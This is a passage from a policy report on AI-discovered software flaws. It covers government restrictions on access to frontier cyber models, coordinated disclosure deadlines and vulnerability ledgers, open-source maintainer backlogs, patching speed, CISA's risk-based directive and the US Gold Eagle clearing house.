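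American officials also worried about foreign partners. Semafor reports that they thought Mythos had reached a partner with close links to China, apparently a South Korean telecommunications company. A developer can check such a company's documents, but an intelligence agency may know things about it that the developer cannot find out. This is a good reason for the government to have some say in who gets the least restricted models.

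Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the June order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the government had made its own assessment of the risks and that such a letter needed no review by other departments. He added that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary review process. These letters are faster than a formal rule, which could take months while attackers used a dangerous model, but the need for speed does not explain why the government gave no reasons afterwards.

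The weakest part of the American case is restricting access by nationality. The Chinese group used commercial accounts and pretended to be doing defensive work, so it would presumably have lied about its nationality too, whereas an honest hospital in Canada would have obeyed the restriction. Excluding allied defenders also does Americans some harm, because Americans use much of the same software and benefit when a foreign company finds a flaw in it.

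Past controls have also pushed other countries to find substitutes. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. America's power to deny access to satellite navigation led Europe to build its own system, Galileo, even though they were allies. AI models are harder to copy than encryption because training one takes scarce chips and a great deal of money. Yet GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview within five months, so controls on any one model would probably delay others by months rather than years.

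There is therefore a strong security case for restricting models with few safeguards to vetted users, including vetted allies, but a weak one for cutting off every foreigner from a public model because of a safeguard bypass that reveals nothing new.

### Restrictions and agreements since July

The US government tightened access again in September. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September only to US organisations, and for the first time left Britain's AISI out of pre-release testing. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

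A US official said the reason was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This is the argument for giving defenders a head start, applied to a country. The official also claimed that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the policy had not always delayed AISI's access until public release.

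The White House reversed the request in October. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that AISI would again be able to test models before release. When Bloomberg asked him how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Britain is one of America's closest allies, and it lost and regained access within weeks, so other countries have little reason to expect better treatment.

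On 15 November, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The signatories promised to help protect the technology and infrastructure behind advanced AI, and agreed to set up working groups on security, supply chains and AI adoption, according to A News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Neither that report nor The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) mentions any guarantee that the United States' partners will have access to AI models.

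Developers have made their own agreements. OpenAI announced in November that it was giving NATO's communications agency access to its defensive models, and that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month. It also has partnerships with ENISA and the cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. These arrangements help allied defenders now, but OpenAI cannot promise to ignore an export order, so its partners still need an assurance from the US government.

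### Remedies and what they cost

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that a dependent country try to make its access more reliable and also prepare to manage without it. The dollar figures below are their rough estimates.

| Remedy | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the producing country | Political concessions, such as limits on cooperation with China | A later government can abandon it |
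| Guaranteed access for defenders | Vetting and secure accounts; less freedom for the producing country | Protects only those on the list |
| Several suppliers | Extra contracts, staff time and regular tests of switching | One government may control all of them |
| Open-weight models on domestic computers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | May lag behind the best closed models |
| A domestic frontier model | Billions of dollars, rising each year | Likely to be behind when finished |

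An agreement should set out in advance when the producing country may restrict a model, how much notice it will give and which allies are exempt. Countries that depend on access may have to make concessions. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a partnership on AI infrastructure. A small country has little to offer alone, which is a reason to negotiate as a group. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) makes the same argument, drawing on earlier cyber crises.

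A producing country could more easily make a narrower promise, which is to guarantee access for defenders. Power companies, hospitals and national cyber agencies in allied countries would keep their access even when the government withdrew a model from everyone else. Lutnick's second letter shows that this is workable, since he exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees within two weeks. If a list of vetted allied defenders had been ready, he could have exempted them on the first day. The producing country would give up some control, and each account on the list would be another that spies could steal.

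A bank or power company can use several suppliers without its government's involvement. Woodward and Rogoyski advise using at least two, preferably from different producing countries, with an open-weight model as a fallback. Two American suppliers offer less protection than they seem to, because the US government can restrict both at once, as it did with Anthropic and OpenAI in June. A Chinese supplier avoids this problem, but the Chinese government could also withdraw access, and many governments would not let a Chinese company see their infrastructure code.

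No foreign government can switch off an open-weight model that runs on a country's own computers. The country should download the parameters in advance, because a government can close the website that distributes them. It also needs enough hardware to run the model. The developer of Kimi K3, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips. Employing staff to test and adapt models at national scale would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. GLM-5.3 has made open-weight models a more attractive fallback, but the country still depends on a foreign developer choosing to publish its next model.

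Building its own frontier model would free a country from that dependence, but few countries could afford it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and they expect a single large training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Even a country that could pay would usually have to use American chips. After the June shutdown, France announced a further €655 million for national AI, according to QUT's *The US government can shut off access to AI at will*, but that is much less than the price of one such cluster. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public AI programme, draws about 5 megawatts, compared with 130 to 180 for a frontier training cluster.

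Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a determined country can build a model about as capable as last year's. Such a model would be good enough to sort alerts, review code and decide which patches to install first, but it would miss some flaws that a newer model could find.

For most countries, testing an open-weight model as a fallback and negotiating a guarantee of access for critical defenders is better value than building a national frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski would put basic security ahead of any spending on training models. A water utility with separate networks, strong passwords and good monitoring keeps those protections whatever the US or Chinese government decides about access to AI.

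## Disclosing thousands of flaws without helping attackers

A country or company with secure access to the best model still has to get the flaws it finds fixed, usually by someone else. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure gives the software's maker time to fix a flaw in secret, but the finder will publish it when that time is up, whether or not a patch is ready. Without that deadline, a maker could ignore a report for years while its customers didn't know about the flaw.

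The usual deadline for fixing a flaw before it is disclosed has long been 90 days. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that hunts for flaws in widely used products, found that one software company responded 40% faster over seven years of such deadlines and another doubled how often it issued security updates. The team extended its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, but makers with paid staff can evidently meet a fixed deadline.

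### Anthropic's deadlines

Anthropic has used the 90-day limit for the flaws its models find. On 16 November it announced shorter limits for reports from 1 January 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

| Situation | Reports up to 31 December 2026 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical or high severity, no patch yet | 90 days | 30 days |
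| Lower severity, no patch yet | 90 days | 45 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | About 45 days | 30 days |
| No reply: Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator | After 30 days | After 15 days |
| Attackers already use the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the remaining rules. A human researcher normally confirms each finding before Anthropic reports it. Anthropic labels the report as AI-generated, adds a candidate patch where it can, and agrees on a pace with the maintainers before sending them many reports. A maintainer who is close to a fix can get 14 more days. If Anthropic and the maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating.

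### Proving a discovery without revealing it

A finder's claims are hard to check while the flaws are kept secret. In April, Anthropic announced that it had found thousands of serious flaws, but it could publish the details of very few. It now keeps a public ledger of cryptographic commitments, which let it later prove what it knew when it posted them.

A commitment relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a document of any length into a short string of fixed length. Anthropic uses one called SHA-3-512. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string or to write a second document that produces the same string.

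If Claude found the flaw in the picture library, Anthropic would write a record of the project, the faulty line, the date, the technical details and the steps to reproduce the crash. It would publish only the record's hash in the ledger, so an attacker who read the entry could not tell that it concerned a picture library. After the disclosure period, Anthropic would publish the record itself, and anyone could recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the ledger. A match would prove that Anthropic had this exact record when it published the hash.

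The record has to include a long description so that attackers can't guess its contents. If it held only a project's name and a type of flaw, an attacker could hash every likely combination and look for a match.

A match doesn't prove that the flaw is serious, or even real. The commitment date is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared. An outsider should rely on the day somebody else first saved a copy of the ledger containing the hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) promises never to remove a hash, so outsiders can at least count the findings that Anthropic withdraws. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, they see only a hash and a date.

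### What became of Glasswing's findings

Project Glasswing's partners found most of the reported flaws, 129,000, in their own code. Anthropic had found another 5,500 by October by scanning open-source code. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that more than 33,000 flaws, about a quarter of the total, have been rated critical or high so far. Anthropic's figures come from a survey of some of the partners, and the company believes the true impact is at least five times as large.

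Outsiders can check very little of this, because companies often fix their own products quietly. Mozilla is a partial exception, since Firefox's code is public. It found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's May update on Glasswing. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws and rated 400 of them high or critical in severity.

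The open-source findings are easier to track because Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) recorded some of the first totals in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 (serious ones only) | 6,376 |
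| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (serious ones only) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Public identifiers assigned | 88 patched flaws | 733 identifiers |

By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from 6% in May. The share should rise further, since many reports were recent. Findings reached maintainers by two routes. Of the 5,087 reported, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside check, often because the maintainers had asked for them. The other 1,862 came through the security firms. Thousands of confirmed findings had not reached a maintainer by that second route. Some were duplicates, but Anthropic concedes that many had just not been reported yet.

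The firms' 94.2% confirmation rate also calls for caution, because it covers only the 17% of candidates that they checked. The firms work for Anthropic, and their "confirmed" findings include flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer will probably never fix.

The harshest outside assessment is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes, whereas Anthropic counted 629. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains most of the difference. VulnCheck's count covers findings with the status "fixed" in the ledger, while Anthropic's includes every flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Anthropic's count is the better measure of repairs, though neither measures how many users have installed them.

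The ledger defines a "duplicate" as a flaw that Anthropic itself had entered twice. Duplicates jumped from two to more than 1,600 in two months, which shows poor bookkeeping that took up some maintainers' time. VulnCheck also took the jump as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's double entries are not evidence of that.

VulnCheck counted 442 CVE entries credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had used only two of those flaws. It concludes that the flaws are of little use to attackers. The low number could equally mean that disclosure is working, since its purpose is to get flaws fixed before anyone attacks them. Few flaws from any source are ever exploited, so two out of 442 does not show which explanation is right.

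### Why so few findings end in a patch

Checking is slow because a person has to reproduce each finding. In an earlier project, Anthropic staff confirmed and reported one flaw in Firefox, and by then Claude had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla asked them to send all the crashing inputs in bulk, without checking each one first. Mozilla employs engineers who can sort through unchecked reports, but many open-source projects have only one or two volunteers.

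Anthropic responded in October with OSS Scanner, the service that runs its free scans. Projects that join receive the model's reports without a human checking them first. The reports have no fixed deadline, and a project can pause them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a test in which professional testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but already known or repeated, and one invalid.

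Maintainers' experience varies much more than that test suggests. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better, especially when they came with a working exploit that an engineer could run immediately. Daniel Stenberg of curl spent hours in May on five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos Preview. Only one was a real flaw, and its severity was low. VulnCheck later counted 34 published reports from Anthropic to curl. The project had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low-severity flaws and not yet decided on nine.

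These results are compatible with a high confirmation rate, because a tester can confirm a crash that the maintainer knows no attacker could trigger. Curl is also unusually well examined, so it may have fewer serious flaws left. Severity ratings are a more general problem. Cornelißen cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A volunteer who trusted Claude's ratings would treat almost every report as urgent.

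In response, curl's maintainers have since 26 October required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be made in public. They had already ended their bounty programme after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Help Net Security's *Big tech companies step in to support the open source security ecosystem* (2026). Public reporting spares them the work of keeping minor flaws secret, but an attacker can read about those flaws as soon as the maintainers do, and a reporter may misjudge which ones are minor.

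Some projects have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, and it does. The unreported flaws then stay on Anthropic's list, where no deadline applies and nobody is working on a patch.

Money helps up to a point. In March, seven companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million for open-source security through the Linux Foundation (2026). Divided among the 37,966 candidate flaws on Anthropic's dashboard alone, that would be about $330 each, enough for a few hours of a specialist's time. Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel warned that grants alone would not solve the problem and that projects needed people to help sort the reports. In June, about 20 organisations set up Akrites, a shared response team for critical open-source projects.

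Checking reports more carefully before sending them also seems to help. Cornelißen's small service found 120 flaws in 15 projects, checked every one and attached evidence, and he says maintainers have fixed 80%. He benefits from a high figure, and 120 reports are far easier to check than 5,000. Still, the gap between 80% and 12% is large enough to suggest that finders should count repairs instead of candidate flaws.

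A patch also needs a CVE entry, because many companies use software that compares their systems with the CVE list and may overlook a patch without one. By November, Anthropic's findings had received 230 CVE entries and 503 advisories on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and some maintainers had published a fix with neither. The CVE list itself nearly lost its funding in 2025. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, describes a proposed US law that would place the programme under CISA, with a 15-member board and a plan for modernising it. Secure funding would allow the programme to keep issuing entries, but NIST no longer analyses every entry, so somebody would still have to work out which products contain each flaw.

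### Should the deadline be shorter?

Anthropic argues for a 30-day deadline on the grounds that flaws no longer stay secret for 90 days. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that the company is seeing more cases in which different people find the same flaw, and that it expects other models will increasingly find what one model can. Suppose the chance of somebody else finding a given flaw used to be 5% a month, or about 14% over three months. If better models raise the monthly chance to 20%, the chance over three months rises to 49%. These rates are invented, but they show why a period that was once fairly safe may not be now.

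Project Zero has reached the same conclusion more gradually. It now publishes details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, even if the patch came out only the day before. It used to allow an extra 30 days for users to install the patch. It will cut the 90-day period to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

This argument works only if the shorter deadline produces an earlier patch. It probably will if the maker could move faster but has other priorities. But if the maker is already working as fast as it can, the finder publishes an unpatched flaw, and the chance that attackers know about it rises from 20% to 100%. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told ITPro that maintainers would eventually burn out and give up.

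Even when each flaw can be patched quickly, a batch of reports can take months to clear. In May, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, well within 30 days. If a volunteer received ten such reports on the same day and handled them one after another at that rate, two would be patched by day 30, six by day 90 and all ten by day 140. The two-week average is also probably too low, because it excludes flaws that had not yet been patched.

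Anthropic's own conduct suggests that even 90 days has been too short for some maintainers. In June, VulnCheck identified ten flaws that Anthropic had not disclosed by the deadline. In November, the company began giving maintainers 30 extra days to fix serious flaws that were overdue. This allowed up to 120 days for old reports just as Anthropic announced a 30-day deadline for new ones.

Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the code before and after a patch, known as patch diffing, which weakens the case for keeping the technical details secret long after the patch is out. Users of products that include shared code are especially exposed, because the original project may publish a fix before the product makers ship it. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, describes this as an "upstream patch gap".

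Anthropic and Project Zero also disagree about severity. Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline because attackers are no less likely to find a minor one. That is probably right about the chance of discovery, but a serious flaw does more harm once found, which justifies more urgency. Anthropic's approach has a practical weakness. If the model rates nine findings in ten as serious, nearly all of them will have a 30-day deadline until a busy maintainer objects.

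Thirty days is a reasonable limit for a company with paid engineers and automatic updates. It is fair to volunteers only if the finder has done most of the work, including a reliable demonstration and a tested patch, and sends no more reports than the volunteers can handle. Anthropic's policy allows for this, but mostly at Anthropic's discretion. Starting the 30 days when the maintainer receives a usable patch would be more predictable.

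### Abandoned software and shared flaws

Neither 30 nor 90 days helps if nobody maintains the software. Suppose the two volunteers stopped maintaining the picture library years ago, but the waterworks' control screen still contains it. Under the 2027 rules, Anthropic would turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply and normally publish a serious flaw on day 30. Attackers would then learn of an unpatched flaw they could exploit for as long as anyone runs the library.

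Keeping the flaw secret would be worse in the long run, because the waterworks cannot disconnect or shield a machine it doesn't know is vulnerable. The coordinator should use the 30 days to find products that contain the library and warn their owners privately. The public notice can then name the library and explain how to block the dangerous files, while leaving out the exploit. The coordinator has reason to withhold the technical details much longer than usual, because attackers have no patch from which to work them out.

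Anthropic would be less likely to find a flaw in a discontinued commercial product, because its policy covers closed-source software only where it has permission to look, and a bankrupt maker cannot easily give permission. Such products may therefore get the least help from defenders' models, while attackers can search them without permission.

A flaw shared by many makers also needs a longer period, because they have to coordinate their patches. Project Zero allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, which affected processors from several companies, so that chip makers, operating system developers and cloud companies could all prepare repairs. If one of them had released its patch early, attackers could have studied it and used the flaw against systems that were still unpatched. But each company told about a flaw adds people who could leak it.

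For such cases, Anthropic promises to inform every affected maintainer before publication but sets no fixed number of days. That flexibility is sensible if someone sets a common release date and holds the maintainers to it. The next section covers one attempt to organise this, a US clearing house.

### The EU's reporting duty

Unlike voluntary deadlines, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in Europe, obliges makers to report flaws in their products that attackers are already exploiting. The duty applies from 11 September 2026, as *Policy Pulse* noted in July. Under Article 14, a maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available. The reports go through a single platform to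 a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

If the maker of the control screen learned of an attack at nine on Monday morning, it would have to send the warning by nine on Tuesday and the notification by nine on Thursday. It wouldn't need a patch by then. The response team could meanwhile warn other waterworks to disconnect the screen.

The main objection to the reporting duty is that the platform would be a target for attackers, who could break in and learn which products were still unpatched. The duty limits this risk because it covers only flaws that at least one attacker already uses, and the first warning needs little technical detail. If VulnCheck's count is right, only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic would have had to be reported. Officials can reduce the risk further by collecting no working exploits and restricting who can read the reports.

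The same objection applies more strongly to Anthropic. It holds records of thousands of confirmed flaws that nobody is known to have patched, many with instructions for triggering them, and six outside firms handle some of the same material. The hashes in the public ledger don't reveal the flaws, but a thief would target the records behind them. Delays in human checking give thieves more time to steal the findings.

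### What governments may do with flaws they learn of early

A government that learns of a flaw can warn operators, repair its own systems or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. It has several ways to learn of one. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* allows the company, in some circumstances, to pass a flaw to CISA or similar bodies, in the United States or abroad, without the maker's consent. Glasswing partners may now share findings outside the programme, which financial regulators had wanted, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Governments also search for flaws themselves, and the Pentagon has used Mythos to find and patch them in US government systems.

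Sharing information about a flaw more widely is useful when it reaches somebody who can act on it. A banking supervisor who knows about a flaw in common payment software can tell every bank to switch off the affected function, while a single partner could tell only its own staff. But an agency with an interest in hacking may prefer that banks leave the function on so that it can exploit the flaw.

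The United States has a procedure for this conflict, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. Officials from several agencies weigh the benefit of telling the maker about a flaw against its value for intelligence, military or police work, and they may decide to keep it secret. A wrong decision can do serious harm. The WannaCry attackers used an exploit that had leaked from the NSA, which had kept the underlying flaw secret.

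Defenders of the practice argue that some intelligence is worth the risk, and that a rival state would not give up its own flaws in return. That argument depends on the flaw staying secret. At the invented rate of 20% a month, the chance that somebody else finds it within a year is 93%. A government that kept the flaw that long would very probably be leaving its own hospitals open to an attacker who had also found it. Faster rediscovery is therefore a reason for governments to disclose more flaws and to disclose them sooner.

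Governments should also treat flaws differently according to how they learned of them. If a maker reports one because the law requires it, or a developer shares one so that defenders can act, only defensive agencies should be able to use it, and they should pass it to the maker at once. Otherwise companies will have reason to report late or leave out details that defenders need. An agency that keeps secret a flaw it found itself should at least have to justify the decision again every few weeks, because the odds that someone else will find it rise with each new model.

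## Coordinating the patching of many flaws at once

Coordinated patching means deciding who repairs which flaws, in what order, and how the repairs reach the machines that need them. Disclosure only tells someone who can fix a flaw that it exists. Even if the finder follows every disclosure rule, the flaw may go unrepaired because the software's maker has no time to write a patch, or because the patch takes a year to reach a waterworks.

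A software maker and its customers can usually manage the patching of a single flaw themselves. Patching hundreds at once is much harder, because the same few engineers have to write all the patches and the same administrators have to install them. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its October batch. The previous record, set in September, was nearly 1,000, already about ten times the normal monthly load. Microsoft attributed the volume to AI-assisted searching.

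### From a report to a repaired machine

If AI models find flaws in the picture library and 40 other packages in the same week, someone has to check that each flaw is real and remove duplicates. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), the security company ProjectDiscovery found that nearly half of security teams at organisations with 5,000 or more employees already close or put off findings without fully verifying them because they lack the time.

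The coordinator then ranks the real flaws by how much harm an attacker could do with them and how many products contain them. The picture library would rank high because a browser, a bank and a waterworks all use it. The volunteers write the patch, perhaps starting from one a model proposed, and need to test both that the attack fails and that ordinary pictures still open. A patch that rejected every large picture would stop the attack but might block a hospital's X-rays.

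If several makers include the same code in their products, they should release their patches together so that the first patch does not reveal the flaw while other products are still unpatched. This can involve many makers. In October, a 16-year-old flaw came to light in EDK II, open-source code that underlies nearly every maker's firmware, the software that starts a computer.

Everyone involved has to keep the flaw secret until the release date. Participants mark information with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for who may see it, but the labels have no legal force, so secrecy depends on trust. The following week's edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes two failures in October. Details of a flaw called php2shell leaked a day early, and a batch of Linux kernel flaws went to a public mailing list instead of the private one. According to Akamai, an internet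 security company, a researcher published a reconstruction of php2shell before a patch existed, and attempts to exploit the flaw began before most administrators knew about it.

After the release, operators install the patch and confirm that it is running on every affected machine. They may also need to check whether an attacker got in before the patch was installed, because a patch generally does not remove an intruder. If the bank patched its upload page on day three, it would still have to examine what happened on the first two days.

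### A backlog

If a group of maintainers confirms 1,000 flaws a month and repairs 300, its backlog grows by 700 a month and reaches 8,400 after a year. A flaw confirmed at the end of that year would wait 28 months for repair if the group repairs flaws in the order they arrived.

Anthropic's dashboard of open-source findings shows a worse ratio. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic and its contractors sent maintainers about 650 reports a month, while maintainers patched about 100 a month. These maintainers work on many separate projects, so some may have had no backlog while others had a very long one.

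Automation and better ranking help in different ways:

| Change | Growth of the backlog | Wait for a new flaw after a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700 a month | 28 months |
| AI-written patches double repairs to 600 a month | 400 a month | 8 months |
| The same, and 200 of each month's flaws turn out to be duplicates | 200 a month | 4 months |
| Better ranking only; 50 flaws a month are urgent | 700 a month | Days for urgent flaws, longer for the rest |

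Ranking flaws by urgency is probably the easiest way to reduce the danger, although it doesn't shrink the backlog. The ranking has to be accurate. If the maintainers misjudge one urgent flaw in ten, they will put 60 urgent flaws in the ordinary queue over the year.

Automated patches need checking too. GitHub's Agentic Autofix, a tool that writes patches with AI, reruns the project's tests and flaw detectors on the patched code. This catches patches that break something the tests cover, but it gives little protection to a project with few tests. If people must review every patch, their time may also limit how many more repairs automation makes possible.

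### A patch gap

A patch protects a machine only once the operator installs it. Suppose a company has 10,000 affected machines, it patches half of the remaining machines every 30 days, and attackers have a working exploit on day 1. The share still exposed after *t* days is ½ to the power of *t*/30. The last column shows what happens if automatic updates reduce the halving time to a week.

| Day | Exposed, halving every 30 days | Exposed, halving every 7 days |
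|---|---|---|
| 7 | 85% (8,507 machines) | 50% (5,000) |
| 30 | 50% (5,000) | 5% (513) |
| 90 | 12.5% (1,250) | 0.01% (1) |

The early days matter most because 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure, according to a report by the security company Rapid7 on the third quarter of 2026 (cited in Pogorelec, 2026). In the example, 85% of the machines are still unpatched at the end of that week, and half would be even if the number of unpatched machines halved every week.

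Ranking the machines also helps. If only 500 of the 10,000 can be reached from the internet, the company can patch those within three days and stop outsiders from using the flaw to get in. The other 9,500 still matter, because an intruder who gets in with a stolen password can use the flaw to move between them.

Installing patches faster does not help against an exploit that appears before the patch. The security company Mandiant said in March that patches lagged behind exploits by an average of seven days, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Until the patch arrives, operators need another protection, such as switching off the vulnerable function.

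### How quickly organisations patch

The best-known figures on patching in practice concern CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have used. CISA began it in 2021 to tell US federal agencies which flaws they had to fix, and many private companies use it too.

Verizon, a US telecommunications company, publishes a yearly report on data breaches. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 security incidents and 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). Attackers first got in by exploiting a flaw in 31% of the breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that this made flaws the most common way in, ahead of stolen passwords and other credentials, which fell from 22% to 13%.

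Organisations fully remediated 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to full remediation rose from 32 days to 43. IT Brew's *By the numbers* adds that the median organisation had 16 listed flaws to patch, up from 11. Multiplying these counts by the share remediated each year gives about four fully remediated flaws per organisation in both years. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an overall share, but it suggests that organisations fixed about as many flaws as before while the number they had to fix grew.

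Alex Pinto, the report's lead author, similarly said that with such volumes "patch faster" was no longer a useful demand, and that companies should also limit how far an intruder can get, for example by dividing their networks into sections. Verizon found that even the best organisations fix only 30–40% of instances of listed flaws within a week of detecting them.

Verizon's data are not a random sample of the world's organisations, because they depend on cases that investigators, police and contributing companies happened to see. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) dates the incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. They all came before Mythos Preview, so patching was already falling behind before the surge in AI-found flaws.

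ENISA's 2026 assessment found that 45% of the IT service management providers it surveyed in the EU took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. These companies manage other organisations' computers, so one slow provider can leave many customers exposed.

### CISA's new order of priority

On 10 June, CISA replaced its two older patching rules for federal agencies with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. According to CISA (2026), agencies must now fix high-risk flaws quickly and may defer low-risk ones. They have to ask four questions about each flaw:

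- Can people outside the agency reach the vulnerable machine?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that the deadlines range from three to 60 days, and that the least urgent flaws can wait until the machine's next major upgrade. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that a flaw that meets at least three of the criteria must be fixed within three days. Federal deadlines previously averaged two to three weeks. In the most serious cases, the agency must also check whether an attacker has already broken in.

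If these rules applied to the picture flaw, the bank would probably have to secure its upload page within three days, because outsiders can reach it, the attack is easy to automate and the attacker gains full control. The waterworks would have longer, because outsiders can't reach its screen. The rules improve on the CVSS score, which would be the same for both. An agency can lengthen a deadline by reducing the danger, for example by taking the machine off the internet.

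CISA tested the approach on flaws in one unnamed agency's systems. About 1% would have needed patching within three days, and more than 60% could have waited for the next upgrade. One agency is little evidence for the whole government, but if others are similar, staff could patch urgent flaws much faster without doing more work overall. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline yet.

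Agencies must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, requires suppliers to follow matching rules from the same date. Those that don't comply after 7 March 2027 will lose their certification. Unless suppliers have evidence otherwise, they must also assume that attackers can automate an exploit. This is sensible now that models can write exploits.

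CISA's list is a good guide to which flaws attackers have already used. By late October this year, CISA had added only 26 Microsoft flaws, out of more than 4,000 that Microsoft had published, so a company could patch those 26 first with little effort. But CISA lists a flaw only after attackers have used it. The list may also become less useful for predicting attacks, because AI makes it easy to write exploits for flaws that attackers used to ignore. The other three questions partly make up for this, since an agency can answer them before any attack.

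### Gold Eagle, the US clearing house

The executive order of 2 June gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearing house for flaws found with AI. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days late. Under the order published in the Federal Register, its job is to coordinate the search for flaws so that participants don't duplicate work, find and check flaws itself, and organise their repair and the distribution of patches.

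The Treasury leads Gold Eagle and had to consult CISA, the NSA and the National Cyber Director, the president's adviser on cybersecurity. CISA handles much of the practical work. The Department of War, which includes the NSA, also helps manage the clearing house, but public descriptions do not make the NSA's own role clear. A maker may want to know who sees its report, because the NSA has its own interest in using flaws.

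Reports enter through VINCE, an existing platform for coordinating disclosure that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs. The new software helps check reports and remove duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Reports that meet CISA's requirements become cases in VINCE, and CERT/CC's analysts can then coordinate with the flawed product's maker. A team of government and industry engineers would also rank and fix flaws, a White House official told The Record in *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

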